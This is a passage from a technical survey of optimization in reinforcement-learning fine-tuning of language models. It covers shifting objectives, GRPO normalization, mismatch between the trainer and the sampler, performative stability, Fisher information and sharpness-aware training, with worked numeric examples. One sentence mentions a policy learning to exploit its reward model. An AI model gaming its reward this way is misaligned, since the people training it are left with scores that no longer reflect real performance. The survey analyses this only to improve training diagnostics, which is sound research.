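Retraining the reward model can change the score of the same response, so J can rise or fall even when the policy's weights stay fixed. Editing the environment, for instance by repairing a broken tool, changes the outcomes of the same actions. Resetting the reference policy changes the KL penalty. A curriculum that gives the policy harder prompts as it improves changes the set of prompts that J averages over.

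In the KL penalty example from the first section, A earns 0.9, B earns 0.1 and the best weight is w = 2. Suppose training reaches this weight and the code then makes the current policy the new reference. This reset moves the best weight to w = 4. At w = 2, the slope changes from 0 to 0.084 and the second derivative from −0.042 to −0.106. A plot of curvature against training step would show the sharpness more than doubling, even though the policy has not changed.

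Training then climbs to the new optimum:

| Objective | At w = 2 | At w = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus penalty, original reference | 0.674 | 0.644 |
| Reward minus penalty, reset reference | 0.805 | 0.856 |
| Reward alone | 0.805 | 0.886 |

The logged objective rises from 0.674 to 0.856. If we measure the change in weights on the objective after the reset, it contributes about 0.05 of that rise, and the reset contributes 0.13. On the original objective, the same change in weights contributes −0.03, which leaves 0.21 for the reset. Because the split depends on which objective we use, a difference between two checkpoints has no clear meaning until we score both on the same one.

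Filtering prompts by their current success rate can leave the objective fixed. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) proves this for right-or-wrong rewards and a prompt sampler whose weights are a fixed function of the success rate. The expected GRPO update then still follows the gradient of a sum over prompts. Each term in the sum is a function of that prompt's success rate alone, and the sampler determines the function.

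Dynamic sampling is a common filter that discards groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that a prompt's update is proportional to the standard deviation of its group's rewards. This is zero for the discarded groups, so the filter affects only the step size and leaves the objective function unchanged. However, it distorts the logged reward. If the policy solves a prompt 95% of the time, 66% of its groups of eight will be all correct, and the average success rate among the groups that survive the filter is only 85%.

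A curriculum with a moving target changes the objective. The sampler that Okonkwo and colleagues propose favours prompts whose success rate is near a target. If the target is fixed, GRPO with this sampler approximately maximizes a smoothed count of the prompts whose success rate exceeds the target. Suppose a policy solves four prompts 5%, 20%, 40% and 80% of the time. Ignoring the smoothing, the count is 1 with a target of 50% and 3 with a target of 10%, so lowering the target triples the count even if the policy has learned nothing.

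### Updates that are not gradients

At each weight vector w, a training algorithm has an average update F(w), with one component for each weight. If F is the gradient of a smooth function f, then ∂Fᵢ/∂wⱼ and ∂Fⱼ/∂wᵢ are equal, because both are the second derivative of f with respect to wᵢ and wⱼ. The matrix of these derivatives, called the Jacobian, is therefore symmetric. If even one pair is unequal at some w, F is not the gradient of any smooth objective near that point.

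Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, apply this test to discounted reinforcement learning, in which a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ, with γ usually just below 1. The correct gradient discounts the rewards that follow each action and also multiplies the action's whole contribution by γᵗ, where t is now the action's position in the episode. Most code omits this γᵗ factor.

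Their counterexample has two states and one weight for each. In the first state, the good action leads to the second state and the other ends the episode. In the second, the good action earns 1 and the other earns 0. If the policy takes the good actions with probabilities π₁ and π₂, the average update without the second factor is

F₁ = γ π₁(1 − π₁) π₂ and F₂ = π₁ π₂(1 − π₂).

With γ = 0.9 and both probabilities at one half, ∂F₁/∂w₂ is 0.05625 and ∂F₂/∂w₁ is 0.0625. They are equal only when γ = 1. Nota and Thomas attribute the asymmetry to the update's state weights, which depend on how often the policy visits each state. The update leaves out how those frequencies change with w.

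They also show that the update can lead to the worst possible policy. In their example, γ is 0 and one weight controls the choice between actions a₁ and a₂ in every state. In the first state, a₁ earns 1 and a₂ earns −1. In the second, a₁ earns −2 and a₂ earns 2, but a₁ also leads to a later reward of 100 and a₂ to one of −100. Always choosing a₁ gives a total of 99, and it is also better under the discounted objective, which counts only the first reward. The usual update adds the immediate incentives from both states, which together favor a₂, so it drives the total towards −99. With only one weight, any continuous update is the gradient of some function. Here that function is −2p, where p is the probability of a₁, so the update does have an objective, but maximizing it gives the worst policy.

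Nota and Thomas reviewed eight algorithms from a popular software library and found that all eight omitted the factor. Only one of the accompanying papers noted the omission. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return, which at least gives the update an objective. According to Lambert, RLHF for language models normally sets γ = 1, and the problem then disappears. It could return in agentic training that discounts rewards over many turns.

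Value networks, such as the one PPO trains to predict future reward, raise a related problem. Temporal-difference training moves the prediction V(s) for a state towards r + γV(s′), the reward received plus the discounted prediction for the next state. It treats this target as constant, even though the target depends on the same network. Suppose three states follow one another in a cycle, with a separate prediction for each, no rewards and γ = 0.9. The average update to V₁ is (0.9V₂ − V₁)/3, and the update to V₂ is (0.9V₃ − V₂)/3. The update to V₁ changes with V₂ at a rate of 0.3, but the update to V₂ does not depend on V₁.

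*Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) notes that for linear predictions, the temporal-difference update is a true gradient when the sequence of states is reversible, meaning it looks statistically the same forwards and backwards. Text generation only adds tokens, so it is never reversible. An update that is not a gradient can still work. Nota and Thomas point out, for example, that linear temporal-difference learning converges under standard conditions. With more general networks, it can diverge or oscillate even without sampling noise, according to *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026). GRPO avoids the issue because it has no value network.

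A missing objective is a more serious problem for landscape diagnostics than a wrong one. Without an objective, there is no height to plot, and the Jacobian can have complex eigenvalues, which correspond to rotation.

### Which parts of GRPO have an objective

GRPO modifies the plain policy gradient in several ways, and only some of them correspond to an altered objective:

| Feature | What the average update follows |
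|---|---|
| Subtracting the group's average reward | The expected return |
| Also dividing by the standard deviation, two reward levels | A function of each prompt's success rate |
| Also dividing by the standard deviation, three or more levels | In general, no function |
| Dividing by response length, no baseline | The average of reward divided by length |
| Dividing by response length, with a baseline | In general, no function |
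| Clipping | The clipped surrogate of the current batch |

Right-or-wrong rewards are a special case because a single number, the success rate p, describes how well the policy does on a prompt. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, consider any advantage that depends only on whether a response is right and how many of the others in its group are right. For any group size, the average update is then κ(p)∇p for some function κ, and integrating κ gives the objective. Dividing by the standard deviation gives approximately the arcsine objective in the previous section, while training only on the right responses gives approximately log p.

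Some recipes also multiply each prompt's update by its share of wrong responses, to emphasize hard prompts. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that for large groups this amounts to maximizing arcsin(√p) + √(p(1 − p)), where p is the prompt's success rate. A small gain in success rate then counts nine times as much on a prompt with a 10% success rate as on one with a 90% success rate.

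The argument fails with three reward levels. *ODRPO* (2026) applies a version of the symmetry test to groups of two responses, where dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages +1 and −1 whenever the rewards differ, however large the difference. Suppose the possible rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and we add up the average update along a path from a policy that always earns 0 to one that always earns 1. The total is 1 if the policy shifts probability directly from the worst response to the best, but 2 if it first moves to always earning 0.5. If the update were the gradient of some function, both totals would equal the difference in that function's value between the two policies. *ODRPO* finds that the violation shrinks in larger groups but remains. In the limit of very large groups, the update for one prompt is ∇J divided by the standard deviation, so it still points uphill on that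 prompt's expected return.

Dividing by response length can cause the same problem even with right-or-wrong rewards. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026) writes the update as ∇K − J∇H. In GRPO, K is the average of reward divided by length, and H is the average of one over length. The baseline produces the second term, and the update is the gradient of an objective only if ∇J and ∇H are parallel everywhere. A prompt with a short right answer, a long right answer and a short wrong answer is enough to break this condition. *TIC-GRPO* (2025) bounds the extra error from variation in length, and this bound does not shrink with larger batches or groups. Dr. GRPO removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation of rewards, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as trading bias for higher gradient variance.

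Clipping is less of a problem. As Nota and Thomas note, a surrogate is an ordinary function when its data and value estimates are held fixed, so each step on it can follow a gradient. The next batch replaces it with another function. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated clipped training with up to eight passes over each batch. The final answer probabilities differed from the predicted ones by at most 0.074 in total, while the endpoints predicted for different algorithms were 0.50 to 1.10 apart.

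Their paper is mainly about rewards that depend on the whole group, such as a bonus for differing from the other responses. Each response then affects the others' rewards and, through them, its own baseline. For a simple pairwise bonus, GRPO follows an altered objective that gives the bonus zero weight in groups of two, a third of its proper weight in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight. If the bonus multiplies a response's quality by its distance from the others, GRPO follows no objective in groups larger than two. In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters had to reproduce the distribution of human answers to opinion surveys. GRPO with two responses per question raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while a version with a corrected baseline lowered it to 0.08.

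### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Even a sound update rule needs data sampled from the policy being trained. Sampling and training software use different numerical routines, so they compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured the effect by building a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. With ordinary sampling software, a 30-billion-parameter model improved until step 280, then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With the matched sampler, it kept improving and reached 0.753.

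In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average disagreement per token was small, but a few tokens differed by nearly 1 in log-probability, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. During the first ten steps of training on school mathematics problems, updates moved 17.3% of token probabilities in the wrong direction, against the sign of their advantage, compared with none when using the matched sampler.

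Common monitoring can miss the problem. In one GRPO run, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while KL estimates based on the trainer's probabilities stayed close to those of a healthy run.

A small disagreement between the trainer and the sampler can bias the gradient. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the trainer gives answer A a probability of 0.80 but the sampler produces it 82% of the time. The score, which is the derivative of the log-probability with respect to A's logit, is 0.2 for A and −0.8 for the other answer. Its average is zero under the trainer's probabilities, but 0.82 × 0.2 − 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.02 under the sampler's. If both answers have the same advantage, the average update should be zero. Instead, it pushes the trainer's probabilities towards the sampler's when that advantage is positive and away from them when it is negative.

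Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate this numerical error from the error caused by a sampler with out-of-date weights. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 steps on an arithmetic game, using either a sampler that rounds its weights to 8 bits or one that never received the new weights. They measured the KL divergence from a model trained without mismatch, in multiples of the typical divergence between two such models trained independently:

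| Update | Deviation, 8-bit sampler | Accuracy, 8-bit sampler | Deviation, stale sampler | Accuracy, stale sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, uncorrected | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance weights | 0.74 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 0.80 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |

Training without mismatch reached 46.5% accuracy, compared with 8.2% for the untrained model. Score centering subtracts the sampler's average score at each position, which was 0.02 in the example above. It works well for rounding error because that error stays roughly constant. But a stale sampler falls further behind with every update, and the remaining bias feeds into the next one. Resynchronizing the sampler breaks this loop.

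*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that token-level importance weights do not correct for the text before the token. The per-token ratios in the previous section have the same limitation.

The same weights therefore have two expected returns, one for the trainer's version of the policy and one for the sampler's. Fresh rollouts measure the sampler's return. If the sampler rounds weights to 8 bits, a small perturbation leaves many rounded weights unchanged and moves others by a whole rounding step, so curvature estimated from small perturbations may partly reflect the rounding.

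### Stable points and optimal points

A model can also change its own data outside reinforcement learning. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower more interest because it predicts a high risk of default, which makes default more likely. The paper distinguishes two kinds of solution. An optimal point has the lowest loss when we score each model on the data that it produces. A stable point has the lowest loss on its own data when we hold those data fixed and vary only the model. Repeated retraining on the latest data can settle only at a stable point.

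In their coin example, a feature x is either 1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + wx, and the prediction influences the coin. With one choice of their constants, the true probability is 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.2wx. Retraining from w = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and converges to the stable point at 0.25. Each model's squared error on its own data is 0.25 − 0.4w + 0.6w², which is lowest at w = 1/3:

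| | w | Prediction when x = 1 | True probability when x = 1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable point | 0.250 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal point | 0.333 | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated. The optimal model is overconfident, but its overconfidence makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the loss by more than the miscalibration adds.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives conditions under which retraining converges to a stable point: the loss must be smooth and strongly convex, and the data must not change too much when the model changes. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems that meet these conditions but whose only stable point has the highest loss of any point.

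The gradient of the loss on self-generated data has two parts. The first is the change in loss on the current data, and the second is the change in loss that occurs because the weights also affect which data are generated. Retraining uses only the first part. In the policy gradient, the first part is zero because the reward of a given trajectory does not depend on the weights, so following the second part alone is a search for an optimal point. If we instead train a language model to predict its own unfiltered outputs, every policy is a stable point, because no other distribution predicts those outputs better on average. Prediction loss on a policy's own text therefore cannot show whether its expected return is high or low.

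Stable points matter more in RLHF when developers retrain the reward model on human comparisons of the policy's latest responses. The new reward model changes the policy, which in turn changes the responses that the reward model scores. The two can settle into a state where neither changes, even though a different reward model and policy would produce responses that people prefer.

### Curvature and loss of plasticity

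A network trained for a long time on one objective may learn a new one more slowly, which is called loss of plasticity. Melo and colleagues list it among the results of unstable policy-gradient training, and they attribute the instability partly to a changing objective.

The one-weight policy shows one way this can happen. Suppose the reward switches from answer A to answer B. If the policy answers A half the time, the slope of the new objective has magnitude 0.25. If it answers A 99.9% of the time, the magnitude is only 0.001, because the policy almost never tries B. Under continuous gradient ascent, a policy that starts at 99.9% takes about 76 times as long to return to even odds as one that starts at 90%. Supervised training on answer B would avoid this problem, because its gradient is largest when the model is most wrong.

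Curvature would give no warning before the switch. At 99.9% the second derivative of the old objective is about −0.001, compared with −0.096 at 80%, so the policy appears to sit on a broad, safe plateau. Deep networks can also lose plasticity in ways this example omits, such as when hidden units stop responding to any input.

Melo and colleagues track an estimate of the Fisher information alongside the curvature of the objective, because an update that barely changes the expected return can still greatly change the policy, and therefore the next batch of data. On mathematics problems, their method removed fewer than 8% of tokens and was up to 30 times as sample-efficient as GRPO with standard settings. GRPO collapsed when trained with their method's high learning rate and small batches. These results are evidence that curvature information helps keep updates stable, but they do not measure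 how well the model could learn a new objective afterwards.

### Scoring every checkpoint on one objective

When the surface moves during training, the fix is to score every checkpoint with the same prompts, environment version, reward function, reference policy and sampler. Any difference in score beyond sampling noise then comes from the weights. This score can also serve as the height of the plotted surface when the training update follows no objective, although the updates need not increase it.

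Liu (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning for Post-Capture Control in Space Debris Removal*, holds the objective fixed to compute a loss landscape for value networks trained to control a spacecraft's orientation. Liu saves the network at the end of each episode and scores all the saved versions on the same states, with temporal-difference targets from one selected policy. The resulting landscape has a fixed shape, so the training path across it is meaningful. However, it does not show how fast the real targets were moving, which may be why training became unstable.

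Scoring every checkpoint on a fixed objective can also mislead. In the reference reset example, every step improved the objective in use at the time, but the score on the original objective falls from 0.674 to 0.644, which looks like failure. In a curriculum, early checkpoints may all score close to zero on the final, hardest prompts, so the plot would not show what the policy had learned on easier ones. If developers retrained the reward model because the policy had learned to exploit it, the old reward model will keep giving the exploit a high score.

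The result depends on which fixed objective we choose, and to explain why the optimizer took a particular step, we still need the objective it was using at that step. We can compute both objectives if we save every version of the prompts, environment, reward model and reference policy along with the weights.

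## Curvature, sharpness and Fisher information

When the prompts, environment and reward function are fixed, the expected return is a function of the policy's weights, and its Hessian describes how it curves around the current weights. Estimating this Hessian takes a large number of rollouts, so researchers usually compute the curvature of the training loss instead, or the Fisher information, which does not depend on the reward. Researchers can use either to detect updates that are too large, but neither is enough to calculate how much return the policy would lose if its weights changed.

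### The Hessian away from an optimum

Estimating the Hessian of the expected return requires rollouts from the current policy, their returns, and the first and second derivatives of their log-probabilities. The Hessian of a supervised loss has no negative eigenvalues at a minimum, but a policy is seldom at an optimum during training, and the Hessian of its expected return usually has eigenvalues of both signs.

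Suppose a softmax policy chooses among answers A, B and C, with one logit for each, and only A earns a reward of 1. If all three are equally likely, the Hessian of the expected reward has eigenvalues 1/9, −1/9 and 0. The positive eigenvalue corresponds to raising A's logit and lowering the other two equally. Equal steps in this direction raise A's probability by increasing amounts until it reaches one half. Raising B's logit and lowering C's by the same amount, or the reverse, reduces A's probability, which gives the negative eigenvalue. Raising all three logits equally changes nothing, so the third eigenvalue is 0. Once A has a probability of 0.8 and the others have 0.1 each, the two nonzero eigenvalues are −0.144 and −0.08, so the expected reward curves downwards in both directions.

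Positive and negative curvature can also cancel when returns are averaged over prompts. If one weight affects the return on two prompts, and the policy solves one 20% of the time and the other 80%, the second derivatives of their expected returns are +0.096 and −0.096. The average return then has zero curvature, although the expected return on each prompt has a slope of 0.16.

This makes "the largest eigenvalue" ambiguous. The rule that training becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness applies to directions in which the loss curves upwards and the return curves downwards. A program that reports the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value may instead select a direction in which the return curves upwards.

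### Why Fisher information is not the curvature of the return

Fisher information needs only the model's own outputs and the gradients of their log-probabilities. Its link to the Hessian comes from the fact that the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1 at every w. Differentiating that sum twice gives

E[s sᵀ + ∇² log p_w(x)] = 0, with s = ∇ log p_w(x) and x drawn from p_w.

The average of s sᵀ is the Fisher information F, so

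F = E[−∇² log p_w(x)], with x drawn from p_w.

The Hessian of the pretraining loss is the average of −∇² log p_w(x) with x drawn from the data distribution q. The Fisher information matrix is the average of the same quantity with x drawn from the model distribution p_w, so the two matrices are identical if the model fits the data perfectly (p_w = q) and close if the fit is good.

For the expected return, the Hessian is E[r(τ)(s sᵀ + ∇² log q_w(τ))]. The bracket averages to zero, so this Hessian is the covariance between the return and the bracket. Fisher information is the average of the first half of the bracket, with no reward in it. Better training does not close this gap. In the one-action example:

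| Probability of A | Fisher information | Return curvature, only A earns 1 | Return curvature, only B earns 1 | Return curvature, both earn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.096 | −0.096 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | −0.096 | 0.096 | 0 |

Fisher information measures how far the outputs move when the weights change. For a small change Δ in the weights, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is about ½ΔᵀFΔ. Raising w by 0.5 from the point where A has probability 0.8 gives an estimate of 0.020, and the exact value is 0.018. The expected return rises by 0.068 if only A is rewarded, falls by 0.068 if only B is, and stays the same if both are.

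If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then by Pinsker's inequality the expected return can change by at most the square root of half the KL divergence, which is 0.095 here. A small Fisher shift can therefore reduce the expected return only slightly, but a large shift may not reduce it at all.

Fisher information is also much easier to estimate than the return's Hessian on long responses. Cross terms between tokens make the Hessian noisy, but in the Fisher information they average to zero and can be left out, because the average score of the next token is zero whatever text came before it. The estimate requires samples of the model's own outputs, which reinforcement learning rollouts already provide as long as the sampler and the trainer agree.

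### Estimating both at 7 billion parameters

Melo and colleagues approximate both matrices using only the network's last layer. This layer multiplies a vector h, which encodes the text so far, by a weight matrix W to produce a logit for every token, and the logits determine the probabilities. The vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens and h has more than 1,000 entries, so the full Hessian for this layer alone would have more than 10¹⁶ entries. The method computes only the curvature along the planned update, which doesn't require building the full Hessian.

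If the update changes W by ΔW, each token's logit shifts by an amount u, its entry in the vector ΔW h. The predicted policy shift is half the variance of u over the tokens that the policy might choose. This makes sense because moving every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. The curvature part of the predicted change in the objective is

½ × advantage × [(u for the sampled token − average u)² − variance of u].

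The calculation omits most of the vocabulary because the sampler restricts each choice to fewer than 100 tokens. The batches in the experiments contained fewer than 10,000 different tokens altogether. The method predicts the step the optimizer would take for each token, and discards tokens whose predicted policy shift is too large or whose predicted change in the objective falls outside a set range.

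Melo and colleagues tested the filter with five times the standard learning rate and one twelfth the standard batch size. Without it, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE, the plain policy-gradient method, all ended well below the model's accuracy before training. The filter prevented this collapse in all three cases. Averaged over eight benchmarks, filtered GRPO needed a ninth as many responses as standard GRPO, compared with a thirtieth on problems from the training dataset. For most of training, the filter discarded under 2% of tokens.

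The predicted policy shift over a whole batch was large in the unstable runs and small in the stable ones. The predicted change in the objective also spiked in the unstable runs, but its size depended on how each algorithm defined and normalized its advantages. The predicted policy shift, which is based on the Fisher information, is therefore easier to compare between algorithms.

The paper also proves that the filter guarantees improvement if the policy shift is small enough. However, the constant in the proof grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. Language-model training normally sets γ = 1, which makes the constant infinite. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental, and all of it comes from a model whose lower layers are excluded from the curvature estimate.

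### Do gradients stay in a few directions?

Gur-Ari and colleagues found in 2018 that gradients in supervised learning lie mostly in a small, slowly changing set of high-curvature directions. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) tested whether this holds when the policy generates its own data. It covers 12 simulated control tasks with PPO, which trains on fresh data, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which also reuses old data. Both algorithms train an actor (the policy) and a critic, which predicts future reward.

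The researchers estimated each Hessian from up to a million state-action pairs and found the 100 directions with the largest eigenvalues. They projected the gradient onto those directions and calculated the share of its squared length that the projection preserved. The PPO networks had about 5,000 weights, so 100 random directions would preserve 2% of the squared length on average. For SAC's actor, with 70,000 weights, they would preserve 0.14%.

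All the networks had a few large Hessian eigenvalues and many near zero, and the 100 directions of highest curvature held far more of the gradient than chance would predict. The share was higher for critics than for actors. It was often higher for SAC's actor than for PPO's, perhaps because SAC's stored data change slowly, which makes its training more like supervised learning. High-curvature directions estimated from 2,048 samples, the amount PPO collects for an update by default, still held a considerable share of the gradient. The high-curvature directions at step 100,000 also overlapped considerably with those at step 500,000, again more for critics than for actors.

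These results suggest that the gradient keeps its low-dimensional structure as the data change. But the Hessians describe the actor's and critic's training losses, and the study did not measure the curvature of the return. It suggests that high curvature in the policy loss probably appears in the return too, because policy-gradient methods rely on a strong link between the two. The results do not establish whether the pattern extends to policies with billions of weights and sparse rewards.

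### The edge of stability

When a network trains by gradient descent on a fixed dataset, sharpness often rises until it reaches the stability threshold of 2 divided by the learning rate and then hovers there. The loss then fluctuates over short periods but keeps falling over longer ones. Cohen and colleagues named this the edge of stability in 2021. With momentum β, the threshold is (2 + 2β) divided by the learning rate.

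In *Investigating the Edge of Stability Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Iordan, Deisenroth and Rosca (2023) looked for this phenomenon in two algorithms that learn to predict the future reward of each action. DQN predicts the average and trains on a loss that is quadratic for small errors. C51 predicts a whole distribution and trains with cross-entropy. They trained the agents on simplified Atari games and varied the source of the data.

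DQN reached the edge of stability on all three fixed datasets: a million moves by a trained agent, a million moves by the same agent acting randomly 30% of the time, and the last million moves from that agent's own training. When DQN instead learned from its own changing experience, sharpness levelled off below the stability threshold, although the loss still became less stable. C51 showed no consistent edge-of-stability behaviour. Its sharpness usually stayed below the threshold on fixed data but rose far above it when C51 learned from its own experience.

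The choice of loss therefore mattered at least as much as whether the data changed. Curvature also predicted performance poorly. DQN showed the same edge-of-stability behaviour on the first two datasets, but played badly after learning from the first and much better after learning from the second, which covered more situations because it included random moves. Jumps in the loss did not always coincide with changes in the reward.

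These are value-learning methods, and GRPO has no value network, so the results do not transfer directly to language-model fine-tuning. Iordan and colleagues also used gradient descent with and without momentum, whereas language-model training normally uses adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which have a different threshold.

### Critical sharpness and two losses

Kalra and colleagues define critical sharpness as 2 divided by the smallest step size that makes the loss rise. Computing it requires no second derivatives, which fast attention software often doesn't support. To find the critical step size, they double or halve a trial step until they bracket it, then narrow the bracket by bisection.

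If the loss is roughly quadratic and the update follows the gradient, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the squared component of the gradient along its eigenvector. For example, if the eigenvalues are 100 and 1 and the corresponding gradient components are 1 and 3, the average is (100 + 9)/10 = 10.9, far below the largest eigenvalue. Critical sharpness therefore measures how far the optimizer can go in the update direction, and it can be low even when another direction is much sharper.

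The critical sharpness of a language model with 7 billion parameters fell quickly at the start of pretraining, then rose for the rest of the 4 trillion tokens. It kept rising during a further 50 billion tokens of training on a more specialized mixture. The learning rate was falling for nearly all of this time, which raises the stability threshold and allows sharpness to grow.

Applying this to the expected return is harder. In the one-action example, a step of any size in the gradient direction increases the return, so the critical step size is infinite and the critical sharpness is zero, even though the second derivative at π = 0.8 is −0.096. In larger models, a large enough step will usually lower the return, but finding that step size requires comparing noisy batches of fresh rollouts at each trial step.

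A variant called relative critical sharpness looks more practical. It is measured by taking the update direction from one loss and finding the smallest step along it that raises another. Kalra and colleagues computed updates from mixtures of mathematics and general web text, then measured how large a step along each update raised the loss on various tasks. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, relative sharpness was about ten times as high for the web text as for the other tasks. The curves for the different tasks crossed at about 70% web text.

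They then trained the model on a billion tokens of each mixture. The model improved most at school mathematics with little web text and a high learning rate, but its general knowledge got worse. The best compromise had about 60% web text, close to the 70% that the curvature measurements suggested.

Kalra and colleagues mention reinforcement learning as a possible use of relative sharpness but do not test it. The update could come from GRPO and the second loss from a fixed sample of pretraining text, so only the update would need rollouts. However, a reinforcement learning update may raise the text loss at any step size, however small. The critical step size is then zero and the relative sharpness infinite, whether the damage is slight or severe. Measuring the step size that raises the text loss by a set amount, such as 1%, would avoid this.

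### Sharpness-aware training

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) tries to find weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. It moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, returns to the original weights, and takes a step using that gradient.

*Flat-RLVR* (October 2026) applies SAM to GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and CISPO, which clip differently. It draws on Lee and Yoon (2025), which it describes as linking a flatter reward to robustness against disturbances in actions, states and rewards. *Flat-RLVR* instead addresses how reinforcement learning can concentrate probability on a few familiar solutions, which raises the success rate on the first attempt but reduces the number of problems the model can solve given many attempts. Pass@256 measures the latter as the percentage of problems the model solves at least once in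 256 attempts.

| Model and method | Pass@1, standard | Pass@1, with SAM | Pass@256, standard | Pass@256, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 15.6 | 15.2 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO | 16.3 | 16.3 | 65.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, CISPO | 15.7 | 15.6 | 65.5 | 68.5 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 6.5 | 6.5 | 48.4 | 50.4 |
| Llama 1B, DAPO | 6.7 | 6.4 | 47.9 | 49.1 |
| Llama 1B, CISPO | 6.7 | 6.6 | 47.4 | 48.7 |
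| Qwen 3B, GRPO | 18.5 | 18.2 | 59.4 | 61.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B on code, GRPO | 56.7 | 54.5 | 85.6 | 89.6 |

Pass@256 rises in all eight comparisons, but most of the gains are small relative to the uncertainty. The paper gives two 95% intervals for the same scores, ±3.7 and ±1.7 for the first GRPO result. The wider one is probably right, since most of the narrower figures look like standard deviations over the three runs. In the first row, nearly all the gain comes from solving about four more problems out of 90 across three 30-problem competitions. On code, the model had a Pass@256 of 91.5 before reinforcement learning, so SAM recovers only part of the drop caused by that training.

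In a single comparison, SAM alone raised Pass@256 by only 1.5 points and cut Pass@1 from 15.2 to 9.8. The full method applies SAM at only one step in ten, shrinks the perturbation radius ρ during training, and shrinks it further when the success rate is low. It also subtracts the average from each row of the gradient, a technique called gradient centralization. The comparison has no run with centralization but without SAM, so we can't tell how much of the full method's gain comes from flatness.

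### What the flatness term does

*Flat-RLVR* breaks the SAM update into two parts. With learning rate α and policy gradient g, the change in the weights is approximately

α(g − ρMg/‖g‖),

where M is the average of advantage × s sᵀ over the responses. The paper describes the second part as a brake on over-amplification. But M includes responses with negative advantages, so it can have eigenvalues of either sign.

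In the one-action example, the update before dividing by the standard deviation is 0.16 − 0.096ρ at a 20% success rate and 0.16 + 0.096ρ at 80%. The flatness term therefore slows learning on the hard prompt and speeds it up on the easy one. This may help explain why SAM alone hurt accuracy and why reducing ρ at low success rates helped.

The effect on diversity can also go either way. Suppose a prompt has two right answers and one wrong answer, with a separate weight for each. The table shows how fast the log-probability gap between the two right answers widens, per unit of learning rate:

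| Common right answer | Rare right answer | Wrong answer | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 75% | 0.113 − 0.101ρ |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.150 + 0.052ρ |

SAM preserves diversity on the harder prompt and reduces it on the easier one. The paper proves that SAM widens the gap no more than GRPO does if the total flatness correction outweighs the leftover terms in the decomposition. Given the decomposition, that condition restates the conclusion. The stronger evidence is a measurement on fixed responses during training. The gap grew less with SAM, and rare correct responses kept more of their probability.

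### Did Flat-RLVR flatten the expected return?

SAM perturbs the weights but reuses rollouts from the unperturbed policy, so it flattens a surrogate for the return. The flatness term depends on the Hessian, and the paper's training code uses a surrogate built from per-token ratios, whose Hessian lacks the cross terms. In the two-action example at π = 0.6, the second derivative is +0.058 for the return and −0.058 for the per-token surrogate. Flattening the surrogate therefore speeds up the update, although flattening the return would slow it.

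The paper checks for flatness by adding small random noise to the weights and measuring how much the GRPO loss rises on a fixed batch of 32 prompts with six rollouts each. The average rise was 0.443 for the GRPO model and 0.060 for the SAM model. Because the rollouts are fixed, this large difference could have explanations other than flatness. If all six rollouts for a prompt earn the same reward, that prompt contributes nothing to the loss, whatever the weights, so a model with more such prompts looks flatter. Clipping also does not limit the loss when a wrong response becomes more probable. A few tokens whose probability jumps from 1% to 50% would each have a ratio of 50 and could dominate the average.

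Fresh rollouts would settle the question. If the surrogate tracked the return exactly and the policy solved each prompt half the time, rises of 0.443 and 0.060 would correspond to falls of about 22 and 3 percentage points in the success rate. With 1,000 rollouts before the perturbation and 1,000 after, each measured fall would have a standard error of about 2 points, easily small enough to distinguish a 22-point fall from a 3-point one.

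The Pass@256 scores are evidence that SAM changes which solutions the policy can find. They come from fresh samples, but only at the final weights, so they provide no information about the return at neighbouring weights.

### The gradient norm as a stand-in for sharpness

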